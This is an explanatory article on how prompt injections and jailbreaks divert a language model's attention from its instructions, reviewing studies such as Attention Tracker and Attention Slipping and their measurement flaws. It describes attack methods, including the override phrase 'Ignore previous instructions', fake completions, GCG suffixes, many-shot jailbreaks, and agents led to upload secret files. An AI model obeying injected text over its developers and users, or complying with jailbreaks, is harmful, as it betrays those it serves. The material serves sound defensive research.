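# How prompt injections and jailbreaks draw a language model's attention away from its instructions

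## How a language model attends to instructions, and how attacks compete for that attention

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. The attacker hides an instruction in text that the model has to process, such as a web page or a CV, so that the model follows it instead of doing its own task. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example. The developer's instruction describes the model as an English grammar correction tool and asks it to fix the errors in the text that follows. That text contains part of a learner's sentence, followed by a statement that the grammar correction is complete, an order to ignore previous instructions, and a new task, which is to write whether the next passage is spam. If the attack works, the model answers "spam" or "not spam" and doesn't correct the grammar.

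Researchers have looked for this switch in the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input counts when the model computes its next word. On ordinary input, certain components called attention heads give much of their weight to the developer's instruction. Hung and colleagues found that during an injection these heads shift weight to the attacker's instruction, which they named the distraction effect. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) reported a related pattern in jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The model's attention to the harmful request falls as the jailbreak becomes more effective.

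Both observations are correlations. The shift in attention could cause the attack to succeed, or it could be a by-product of the actual cause. The difference matters to anyone who wants to detect attacks by monitoring attention or stop them by changing it.

### How attention works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and copy information from earlier tokens into the current one. Meta's Llama 3 8B, one of the models that Hung and colleagues studied, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total.

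*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, describes the operation in terms of queries, keys and values. Each head has three matrices of learned numbers and multiplies every token's vector by each of them. The products are the token's query, its key and its value. The head then takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far, including the current one. A large dot product means a close match. Finally, a function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights:

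$$\alpha_{n,i} = \frac{\exp\left(q_n \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_n \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $q_n$ is the query of the current token $n$, $k_i$ is the key of token $i$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The square root keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. The weight $\alpha_{n,i}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to token $i$. The head's output at token $n$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

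A head's weights always sum to 1, because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators. Any weight that new text receives therefore reduces the weight on the text already there. The table below shows the arithmetic for one head with invented scores, treating each stretch of text as a single token.

| Text | Score | Weight without injection | Weight with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
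| Text to correct | 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Formatting marker | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Injected instruction | 3 | – | 0.64 |

The original instruction loses almost two thirds of its weight even though its score has not changed. A harmless extra sentence with a score of 1 would also have lowered the instruction's weight, to 0.53. A fall in attention to the instruction therefore does not prove an attack, and researchers have to compare attacked inputs with clean ones of similar length.

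In a real model the scores can change too. Each token draws only on the tokens before it, so an injected instruction cannot alter the keys of an original instruction that precedes it. It can alter the queries of later tokens, which have already taken in some of the injected text in lower layers. When the original instruction loses weight, the cause may be other tokens with high scores, which enlarge the softmax denominator, or a query that matches the instruction less well, or both, and the weight alone is not enough to determine which. The weight also does not fully measure influence, because a token with a high weight and a small value vector adds little to the head's output.

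Every token in the prompt has its own set of weights in every head, so a study has to choose where to look. Most choose the last prompt token. The model computes the first token of its answer from the final vector at that position, and Hung and colleagues chose it because it has the most direct influence on the output. They add up the weights that run from this token to all the tokens of the original instruction:

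$$\text{Attn}^{l,h}(I) = \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i^{l,h}$$

Here $l$ is the layer, $h$ is the head, and $I$ is the set of instruction tokens. Hu and colleagues compute the same sum for jailbreaks, using the tokens of the harmful request instead of the instruction tokens.

Measuring attention at the last prompt token has two drawbacks. It shows attention only at the start of the answer, while the model computes new weights for each token it writes. It also misses indirect influence. A token in the middle of the prompt may pick up the instruction's content and pass it on, so that the instruction still shapes the answer even though it receives little direct attention from the last token.

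### One sequence for orders and data

A chatbot or an agent (a program that lets a model use tools such as a browser) receives text from several sources. The developer writes a system prompt with standing instructions, the user types a request, and tools return web pages, emails or files. A chat template joins these into one sequence of tokens, with a marker before each part to show its role and a final marker that opens the model's turn. The last prompt token therefore usually belongs to the template rather than to the user's text.

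*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers intend these roles to carry authority: the system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as commands. But the role markers are also tokens in the sequence. An attention head applies the same three matrices to a token from the system prompt and a token from a stranger's web page, and the formula for the attention weights has no term for who wrote each token. Training can teach a model to treat text after a tool marker as less trustworthy, but the architecture does not enforce this.

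*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, input to a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, since they only predict the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never fully fix prompt injection and should design systems on the assumption that some attacks will get through.

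Ye and colleagues tested how much role markers affect a model's internal vectors. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from those vectors. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With the correct markers, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning. The average was 83% with no markers and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text.

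That is one conversation on one model, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern for other models and roles. The pattern suggests that writing style can override the markers. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data through ordinary injections, and the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. This explanation, based on how the model represents text, is compatible with the attention studies, which look at how much weight the text gets. The heads that normally attend to a user's orders may also attend to text that resembles them, though neither result establishes that link.

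### Prompt injections and jailbreaks

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the definition that Hung and colleagues later adapted. An application joins an original instruction $s$ to some data $x$ and sends the result to a model $f$, which returns $f(s \oplus x)$, where $\oplus$ means joining two strings. The attacker cannot touch $s$ but can replace $x$ with altered data $\tilde{x}$. The injection succeeds if the model, given $s \oplus \tilde{x}$, does the attacker's task instead of the original one. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker places between the genuine data and the injected instruction:

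- nothing at all (the naive attack);
- a special character such as a line break (escape characters);
- a phrase like "Ignore previous instructions" (context ignoring);
- a false statement that the original task is finished (fake completion);
- all of these together (the combined attack).

The grammar case is a combined attack. In tests on ten models and seven tasks, Liu and colleagues found that combined attacks outperformed the other types.

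The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who carries it out. In the direct form, the attacker is the system's main user and types instructions that compete with the developer's. In the indirect form, a third party plants the instruction in a resource that the system will later read, and the main user is often the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. In a simple example from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), an employer asks a model to summarise a candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the CV contains an order to report that this candidate is the best fit.

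NIST defines a jailbreak, by contrast, as an attack by the user meant to get around restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusal to help with dangerous requests. Hu and colleagues divide a jailbreak prompt into the harmful request and the context around it. Some methods surround the request with a role-play scenario, others put a long invented conversation before it, and others add text only after it.

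Text of this last kind is called an adversarial suffix, and it is usually an unreadable string found by an automated search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG repeatedly swaps single tokens in the suffix and keeps the swap that most increases the probability that the model will begin its answer with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is".

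Researchers use the two terms inconsistently. Meta's Prompt-Guard, a trained detector, has separate categories for injections and jailbreaks, but Hung and colleagues counted both as injections when they compared it with their own method. The distinction matters for attention because an injection succeeds when the model neglects an instruction it should follow, while a jailbreak succeeds when the model doesn't refuse a request it should refuse.

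A prompt injection draws attention away from the trusted text, and a model that ignores that text completely has failed completely. In a jailbreak, the model neglects part of the attacker's own request, which the attacker still needs it to answer. A successful jailbreak therefore has to weaken whatever triggers the refusal while keeping enough attention on the request for the model to give a relevant answer. Because of this difference, findings about one kind of attack need a separate test before they can be applied to the other.

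### Scoring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the percentage of attempts in which the attack gets its intended output, but what counts as success varies widely. For an injection, it can be a concrete action. Ye and colleagues counted an attack on an agent as successful when the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server. Early work on suffixes used a much looser rule. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting a jailbreak as successful if the answer contained none of a list of stock phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal".

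Under that rule, gibberish counts as a successful attack, and a fully compliant answer counts as a failed one if it mentions that something is illegal. This can distort studies of attention. If a suffix pulls so much attention from the request that the model rambles, the study would record both a large shift in attention and a successful attack, even though the attacker got nothing useful.

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each input a score, and the user picks a threshold beyond which an input counts as an attack. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the detector ranks a random attack above a random clean input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

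A detector's usefulness depends on how common attacks are, but its AUROC does not. Suppose 10 of 10,000 emails contain an injection, and a detector with an excellent AUROC catches 9 of them while flagging 1% of the clean emails. It will raise about 100 false alarms alongside the 9 correct ones.

Reading attention weights requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal values, not just its text output. NIST uses the term more strictly, for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including any defenses. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that usually only the developer of a closed model can see its attention scores, so the research relies on open models. Hung and colleagues tested five, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues tested four, with 7 to 9 billion.

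Attackers who want to optimize against a model's internals face the same restriction, but they can develop the attack on a different model. Zou and colleagues trained suffixes on open models and found that they also worked, at varying rates, on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude in 2023. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore does not rule out attacks developed with white-box access to another model.

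## Measuring how much attention an injected instruction takes from the original one

Researchers measure the distraction effect by running a model on two versions of a prompt, one clean and one with an injection in its data. They then compare how much attention the original instruction gets in each. The procedure has four steps:

1. Build the prompt with the model's chat template and record which token positions hold the original instruction.
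2. Run the model over the prompt once and read, in every head, the attention weights that run from the last prompt token to the rest of the prompt.
3. In each head, add up the weights on the instruction's tokens.
4. Repeat this for many clean and attacked prompts and compare the averages head by head.

Step 3 gives the sum Attn(I), and step 4 gives one difference for each head:

$$\Delta^{l,h} = \overline{\text{Attn}}^{\,l,h}_{\text{clean}}(I) - \overline{\text{Attn}}^{\,l,h}_{\text{attacked}}(I)$$

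The bars denote averages over prompts. If $\Delta^{l,h}$ is positive, head $h$ in layer $l$ gives the instruction less attention under attack. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 of these differences, one for each head.

Researchers differ in which text they mark as the instruction. Hung and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's turn for four of their five models. For Gemma 2, they put both in the user's turn, separated by the word "Text:". *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) applies the measurement to agents, and marks the user's request as the instruction and the tool's output as the data. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a developer repeats the instruction after the data, the instruction's tokens no longer form a single block, so the measurement has to add up the attention on each stretch.

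Reading the attention weights also takes memory. Kawasaki and Lee's program, like the original one, stores the weights between all pairs of tokens in every head. At 2,048 tokens, this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB. The measurement only needs the weights from the last prompt token, so a program that kept only those could use less memory.

### The drop in Llama 3 8B

Hung and colleagues at IBM Research and National Taiwan University published their observation in April 2025 in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference. They ran Llama 3 8B on Open-Prompt-Injection, the benchmark from Liu and colleagues' work on attack types. The benchmark's prompts combine an original task, such as grammar correction or sentiment analysis, with an injected one.

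The first heatmap has one cell for each attention head, shaded by Attn(I). Some heads attend to the instruction far more on clean prompts than on attacked ones. This difference is clearest in the early and middle layers, and it is small for many heads.

Hung and colleagues drew a second map to show where the lost attention goes, which Attn(I) alone does not reveal. This map averages the heads in each layer but keeps the tokens separate. On attacked prompts, the weight moves from the original instruction to the injected one. They concluded that the separator, the phrase or symbol that the attacker places before the injected instruction, helps to cause this shift. The maps only show where the weight ends up, so they do not test that conclusion.

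They then compared the naive, escape, ignore, fake completion and combined attacks. For each prompt they added up Attn(I) over all layers and heads:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Attn}^{l,h}(I)$$

The total was lower for attacks with higher success rates. Hung and colleagues describe this as a direct correlation between success and the distraction effect. But they compared only five kinds of attack, which differ in length as well as strength. A combined attack adds much more text than a naive one, so length alone could explain some of the correlation.

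Another of their experiments raises the question of what the heads are attending to. The deepset dataset, a public collection of injection prompts and harmless prompts, contains no developer instructions, so Hung and colleagues placed "Say xxxxxx" before every prompt and measured the attention to that. On a small Qwen2 model, they also tried 13 other texts in the same position, including questions, plain statements and gibberish. The attention score still separated attacks from harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.967 for "asfdsasd" and 0.965 for "today is tuesday". The lowest AUROC for any text was 0.893.

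Attention therefore shifts away from the opening text even when that text instructs the model to do nothing. These heads may attend to whatever most resembles an instruction, which is the opening text when nothing in the data resembles one more closely. If so, a drop in Attn(I) is better evidence of what the data contains than of how closely the model follows the original instruction.

### One head or an average over all heads

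The size of the measured effect depends heavily on whether a researcher reports single heads, a selected group, or the average over the whole model. In the data that Hung and colleagues used to select heads, 83.5% of Llama 3 8B's heads gave the instruction less attention on average under attack. But the gap between clean and attacked values exceeded a margin of four standard deviations on each side in only 0.3% of heads, about three out of 1,024.

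The drop in 83.5% of heads is weaker evidence than it looks. Hung and colleagues made the attacked inputs by appending an attack to the clean ones, so every attacked input was longer, and length alone may account for much of the drop. In the remaining 16.5% of heads, the average did not fall. Extra length alone cannot explain that, so the match between the last token's query and the instruction must have changed.

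Averaging over all heads can hide a large change in a few of them. If attention to the instruction falls by 0.5 in three of 1,024 heads and stays the same in the rest, the average falls by only about 0.0015. *"Important You should give me full credits!"* (2026), a study of automatic grading with Qwen3-4B, averaged over all layers and heads and found that attention to the grading rubric fell by about 0.001 under attack. A drop of that size could reflect a drastic change in a few heads or no important change in any.

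The average is still useful for checking that a result does not depend on a lucky choice of heads. If researchers pick heads because they separate clean from attacked inputs, those heads will necessarily show a large difference on the same data. The size of the drop in those heads therefore means little until it is measured on other prompts. Hung and colleagues did this for Qwen2 on three datasets and found the largest differences in the same heads each time.

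### Raw sum or share

The formula for Attn(I) is a raw sum. Kawasaki and Lee point out that the public code of Hung and colleagues computes something else, the instruction's share of the attention that goes to the instruction and the data together:

$$\text{Share}^{l,h} = \frac{\text{Attn}^{l,h}(I)}{\text{Attn}^{l,h}(I) + \text{Attn}^{l,h}(D)}$$

Here $D$ is the set of data tokens. The two measures differ because the share excludes the chat template's tokens, which are also part of the prompt and which Qin and colleagues treat as a third segment.

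The table below shows how the measures can disagree, using invented weights for one head.

| Case | Instruction (raw sum) | Data | Template | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Attention moves to the template | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Attention moves from the template to the data | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the second row the raw sum halves, although the data has gained no attention. In the third row the raw sum stays the same while the data's weight triples. In both cases the share is a more useful measure of whether the data is displacing the instruction. Qin and colleagues chose it for this reason and call it the attention competition ratio. They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

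The share can exaggerate small shifts in heads that attend mostly to the template. If an amount $\delta$ of attention moves from the instruction to the data, the share falls by $\delta$ divided by the total attention to both. For example, a head might put 0.99 of its attention on the template, 0.008 on the instruction and 0.002 on the data. Moving 0.006 from the instruction to the data then lowers the share from 0.8 to 0.2, even though the two together receive only 1% of the head's attention. A study that reports shares should therefore also report the total attention to the instruction and data.

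The discrepancy affects how to read the original results, because the paper's formula and the published code give different numbers. A threshold that suits one measure will not suit the other. The later studies by Kawasaki and Lee and by Qin and colleagues both use the share, so their results are easier to compare with each other than with a raw sum.

### A misplaced token boundary

Kawasaki and Lee also found a bug in how the original code locates the instruction. Many models expect a special token at the start of every sequence. The code first applied the chat template, which for most of the models already includes this token, and then passed the result to a tokenizer that added it again. The second copy shifted everything after it one position to the right, but the code still used the unshifted positions for the instruction and the data.

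A related error affected the measured lengths of the instruction and the data. The code counted the tokens in each by running it through the tokenizer separately, and the tokenizer could add its special token there too, making the count one too high. Qwen2's template contains no explicit start token, so the first error did not occur with that model, but Kawasaki and Lee report that the second one did. They corrected both errors by turning off automatic special tokens in all three tokenizer calls.

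An error of one token matters little when the instruction has 50 tokens and attention is spread evenly across them. It matters more when the instruction is as short as "Say xxxxxx", or when the neighbouring token belongs to the template and draws a lot of attention. The practical effect seems limited. Kawasaki and Lee repeated the detection test on the deepset data with the corrected code and, for four of the five models, got the same AUROC as the original to two decimal places. The AUROC for Llama 3 8B fell from 0.99 to 0.92. They did not run the old and new code side by side in that comparison, so the bug may not account for the whole difference.

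Anyone who repeats the measurement can easily catch this kind of mistake by converting the marked positions back into text and checking that they contain the instruction and nothing else.

### Why the control has to be as long as the attack

Any added text takes some attention from the instruction, and a worked example shows how much of a drop this dilution can cause. Suppose that in one head, each of ten instruction tokens has a score of 2 and each of 20 data tokens has a score of 0. In the softmax, each instruction token has an unnormalized weight of $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and each data token has a weight of $e^0 = 1$, so the ten instruction tokens have a total weight of 73.9.

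| Text added to the data | Calculation | Attention to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 / (73.9 + 20) | 0.79 |
| Ten neutral tokens with score 0 | 73.9 / (73.9 + 30) | 0.71 |
| Ten injected tokens with score 2 | 73.9 / (73.9 + 20 + 73.9) | 0.44 |

Attention to the original instruction is 0.35 lower in the attacked prompt than in the clean one. Length accounts for 0.08 of this drop, because ten neutral tokens would have had the same effect. The other 0.27 comes from the injected tokens' higher scores, and only this part is specific to the injection. Isolating it requires adding harmless text of the same length to the clean prompt, in the same place as the injection.

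This example leaves out another effect of length. Longer data puts the original instruction further from the last prompt token, and in models such as Llama 3, the attention score between two tokens depends partly on the distance between them. A control text of equal length in the same position keeps that distance constant.

Pairs of prompts that look well matched can still differ in length. For a dataset of attacks on an email assistant, Kawasaki and Lee produced clean versions by having GPT-4o-mini delete the injected text from each email and leave the rest unchanged. They told the model not to pad the result, and accepted an empty email if the original contained only the attack. The emails in each pair differ only in the injection, as they intended, but this makes the attacked email longer.

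Hung and colleagues concluded that the length of the data has minimal impact on the score. They kept the instruction fixed, gave Llama 3 data of different lengths, and then added an attack string to the same data. The score fell as the data got longer, but the fall was negligible compared with the increase in length. This test is useful because it compares an attacked input with a longer clean one. They averaged the score over only the heads they considered important, so the result may not hold for other heads.

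The formula for dilution shows why. If every instruction token scores $g$ higher than every data token, and there are $n_I$ instruction tokens and $n_D$ data tokens, the instruction's share is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{n_D}{n_I}\, e^{-g}}$$

The table below applies this to ten instruction tokens.

| Data tokens | Share if $g = 2$ | Share if $g = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
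| 200 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

A head with a gap of 5 hardly changes when the data grows from 20 to 200 tokens, but ten injected tokens that score as high as the instruction would still cut the instruction's share of the attention to 0.50. A search for heads that clearly differ between clean and attacked prompts is also likely to pick heads like this. The finding that length hardly matters could therefore be correct for the important heads on short prompts but wrong for the average over all heads.

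It could also become incorrect on long prompts, because even the head with a gap of 5 loses more than half of its share at 2,000 data tokens. Kawasaki and Lee found that the scores of clean and attacked prompts largely overlapped on agent tasks. Those tasks had much longer inputs, but they also differed in other ways.

An equal-length control made of neutral text can show that the injected text attracts more attention than filler would, but not that malice is the cause. A harmless request in an email might score just as high.

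### Newer and larger models

Hung and colleagues tested models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters. Two studies from 2026 repeated the measurement on larger models, and both separated successful attacks from failed ones.

In August 2026, Qin and colleagues measured the original instruction's share of attention in six open models, from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B. They used four tasks, including translation and summarisation, and six versions of the developer's instruction, ranging from weak to strongly worded. Injected instructions lowered this share throughout. A score based on Hung and colleagues' method separated clean from attacked prompts perfectly in all six models (AUROC 1.000).

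The drop also appeared when the model did not follow the injected instruction. In the sentiment task, Qwen3-8B resisted all 500 test attacks under each of the two strongest instructions, but its attention to the original instruction still fell far enough for the score to flag all of them.

Qin and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on the attention shares of all the heads, one to predict whether a prompt contained an injection and the other to predict whether an injection would succeed. For Qwen3-8B, the first relied on only about ten heads per task, and in most of them a lower share for the instruction pointed to an injection. The second typically needed 100 to 300 heads, and in roughly half of those a higher share pointed to a successful attack.

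That last result does not fit the simple account that attacks succeed by drawing attention away from the instruction. It calls for some caution, though, because when a classifier combines hundreds of heads that behave alike, the sign it assigns to one head depends on all the others. A head can receive a positive sign even if its attention to the instruction falls in successful attacks. A more direct test would be to compare each head's average attention to the instruction in successful and failed attacks.

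Gupta and Tembey's result in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026) is closer to the original claim. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, two open models from 2026 with about 35 and 26 billion parameters. Each model received 2,000 attacks hidden in material such as support tickets and server logs, and 1,000 harmless documents in the same prompt template. Another language model judged whether each answer followed the injected instruction, and by its judgments 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

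The attack score rises as attention to the original instruction falls. Each AUROC figure measures how well the score separates one group of attacks from a set of harmless documents, which is the same for every group.

| Model | Mean score, successful attacks | Mean score, failed attacks | AUROC, successful attacks | AUROC, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.808 | 0.475 | 0.949 | 0.691 |
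| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.771 | 0.522 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

On both models, the instruction lost more attention in successful attacks. Failed attacks were still somewhat distinguishable from harmless documents, which agrees with Qin and colleagues' finding that an injection can draw attention even when the model doesn't follow it. But the separation was much weaker than in their results. Qin and colleagues used standard attack templates on short, well-defined tasks, whereas many of Gupta and Tembey's attacks were worded to blend in with the surrounding document.

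This is better evidence than the original comparison of five attack types, because Gupta and Tembey sorted individual prompts by outcome. But they matched the harmless documents to the attacks only by template, and they warn that the scores may also reflect differences in wording, length, source or type of attack.

One such difference comes from how Gupta and Tembey built the dataset. To get more successes, they appended a directive to failed attacks, telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request. These strengthened attacks make up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma (41%). The directive makes the data longer and comes near the end of the prompt, so it may attract attention whether or not the model obeys it. On Qwen, only 53 of the 800 successes (about 7%) were strengthened this way, yet the gap between successful and failed attacks was just as wide. The appended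 text therefore probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though the other differences could still contribute.

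## Measuring how much attention a jailbreak takes from the harmful request

A harmful request has a natural baseline, which is the attention it gets when a user sends it alone. In July 2025, Hu and colleagues used this baseline to measure attention slipping. They kept the request fixed and measured the attention it gets from the last prompt token, with and without the context that the attacker builds around it. In each head, the attention rate is the attention with the context divided by the attention without it:

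$$\text{AR}^{l,h} = \frac{\text{Attn}^{l,h}_{\text{with context}}(R)}{\text{Attn}^{l,h}_{\text{without context}}(R)}$$

Here $R$ is the set of request tokens. An attention rate of 1 means the context made no difference, and a rate of 0.3 means the head gives the request 30% of its original attention. The rate can rise above 1, for example if the context makes the last token's query match the request better.

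Because the rate is a ratio, it doesn't show how much attention a head originally gave the request. The table below lists invented values for three heads.

| Head | Attention without context | Attention with context | Attention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.180 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.004 | 2.0 |

Head A moves 0.42 of its attention away from the request and head B moves only 0.007, but both have a rate of 0.3. Head C has a rate of 2, although its attention changes too little to matter. Hu and colleagues report the distribution of the rate over all layers and heads, in which A, B and C would count equally.

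### A suffix search from start to finish

GCG suits this measurement because it adds text after the request without changing the request. Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. They ran the search for 2,000 steps with a 60-token suffix on four open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B v0.2. On Gemma 2, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. It also fell on the other three models.

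The suffix had 60 tokens throughout, so its content, rather than its length, must have caused the fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Dilution alone may account for the initial drop from 1 to 0.8.

The softmax formula gives an idea of how much the content had to change. Let $Z$ be the softmax denominator without the suffix, and let $S$ be the amount that the suffix adds to it. If the suffix changes nothing else, the attention rate is

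$$\frac{Z}{Z + S}$$

A rate of 0.8 requires $S = 0.25Z$ and a rate of 0.3 requires $S = 2.33Z$, so the same number of tokens would need about nine times as much unnormalized weight as at the start. Alternatively, the suffix may have changed the last token's query so that it matched the request less well. The request's keys cannot have changed, because the suffix comes after the request.

A fall in attention did not guarantee that an attack would succeed. Attention to the request fell on Llama 3.1 too, but in another experiment with nearly the same settings, GCG succeeded on only 11% of requests to that model, compared with 63% of requests to Qwen2.5 without a defense. Failed injections also drew attention away from the original instruction. Hu and colleagues compared the start of the search with its end, not successful attempts with failed ones, so we can't tell from their result whether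 the requests that got through had lost more attention than the rest.

The experiment also has no control for the search. A suffix that changes how the answer begins may have to attract attention whatever its purpose. Running the same search on harmless requests, with an unlikely but harmless opening as the target, would help show whether the fall in attention to the request is specific to jailbreaks.

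### Masking parts of a finished jailbreak

Many jailbreak methods don't produce a clear series of steps from a useless prompt to a working one, so Hu and colleagues worked backwards from finished jailbreaks. They replaced a random part of the context with the placeholder "x" and left the harmful request intact. They masked 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and none of the context, and measured the attention rate and the attack success rate at each level. To identify successful attacks, they used a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers, which avoids some of the errors that come from checking answers against a list of refusal phrases.

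The experiment covered three families of jailbreak:

- an optimized suffix, from GCG;
- a readable template around the request, which a method called AutoDAN rewrites automatically until the model complies;
- a many-shot jailbreak, which puts invented dialogues before the request, showing an assistant that answers harmful questions.

Many-shot jailbreaks normally contain many dialogues, but memory limits restricted Hu and colleagues to eight. In all three families, the success rate rose and the attention rate fell as they masked less of the context.

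Replacing text with placeholders instead of deleting it keeps the length roughly constant, so the trend is unlikely to come from attention being spread over more or fewer tokens. But placeholders have no meaning, and a model may give them little attention for that reason alone. Masking an ordinary paragraph of the same length around the request would show how much of the trend comes from this loss of meaning.

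Hu and colleagues plot the two trends but give no correlation coefficient. Each combination of model and method has only five masking levels, and any two quantities that depend on how much of the context remains unmasked will be correlated across those levels. The result links attention to success on average, but it is little evidence of how well the attention rate would predict the outcome of a single prompt.

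The attention rate may also fall for different reasons in different attack families. In template and many-shot attacks, some or all of the context comes before the request, so the request's tokens attend to some of it and their keys can change. The attention rate combines this change with any change in the last token's query and with the attention weight that goes to the context.

### Defenses that perturb the prompt

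Two existing defenses also restored attention to the request when Hu and colleagues applied them to GCG prompts, although neither targets attention directly. Token Highlighter identifies the tokens that contribute most to the jailbreak and shrinks their embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters part of the text in each, and combines the model's answers.

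Hu and colleagues ran each defense at four strengths, starting from zero. As the strength increased, the attack success rate fell and the attention rates rose again. They describe a positive correlation between a defense's effectiveness and the attention it restores, but again give no coefficient.

This adds limited support to the masking result because both defenses, like masking, can damage the suffix. A damaged suffix might stop attracting attention but fail for some other reason. SmoothLLM can also garble the harmful request.

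Some of SmoothLLM's effect on jailbreaks may come from a general loss of comprehension rather than from restored attention. Hu and colleagues tested SmoothLLM and Token Highlighter on a mixed set of jailbreaks that had all succeeded without a defense, at settings chosen for a comparison with their own method, which sharpens attention directly. SmoothLLM cut the average success rate to 29% and Token Highlighter cut it to 48%. The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The models' win rate fell from 83% to 66% under SmoothLLM but hardly changed under Token Highlighter.

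### Which heads lose attention

The median attention rate of 0.3 on Gemma 2 means that half of the measured rates were 0.3 or lower, so the drop was widespread. But the median pools all the heads, so it doesn't show whether the heads that lost attention play any part in refusing.

In an earlier paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in a model's internal vectors that largely controls whether the model refuses. They then selected attention heads by function, taking the eight in Qwen 1.8B Chat that contribute most to this direction. They ran the model on 128 harmful requests alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length.

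These heads attended less to the request and more to the suffix when the suffix was adversarial than when it was random. They also contributed much less to the refusal direction. Because the random suffixes control for dilution, this is stronger evidence than a comparison with the bare request, but Arditi and colleagues tested only one small model and one adversarial suffix.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compared maps of attention between tokens in three instruction-tuned models. Jailbreaks consistently changed particular parts of the maps without disrupting attention as a whole. Since the maps average over heads, they can't show whether a few heads caused those changes.

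All of these measurements are correlations. For suffixes, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) also reports a causal test, in which jailbreaks fail when the suffix can no longer influence the template tokens after it.

The four models that Hu and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer versions have replaced them. Unlike many newer models, none of the four writes out its reasoning before answering.

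### Jailbreaks in plain language

Some of the first evidence on plain-language jailbreaks came from individual examples. *Feint and Attack* (2024) mapped attention in Llama 2 7B, averaged over all layers. Attention stayed on the harmful words in a failed attack but moved to harmless phrases in a successful one.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, compared successful and failed jailbreaks more systematically. They used role-play, fictional scenarios and similar techniques in 100 attempts on Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning. They judged the answers by hand and counted 42 successes.

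They measured the share of attention to the prompt that goes to harmful words, averaged over all layers and heads and almost all tokens of the answer. Unlike the attention rate, this measure works even when the attacker changes the original request. Successful attempts tended to have a lower share. In one pair of examples, the share was 4.3% for the failed attempt and 2.7% for the successful one.

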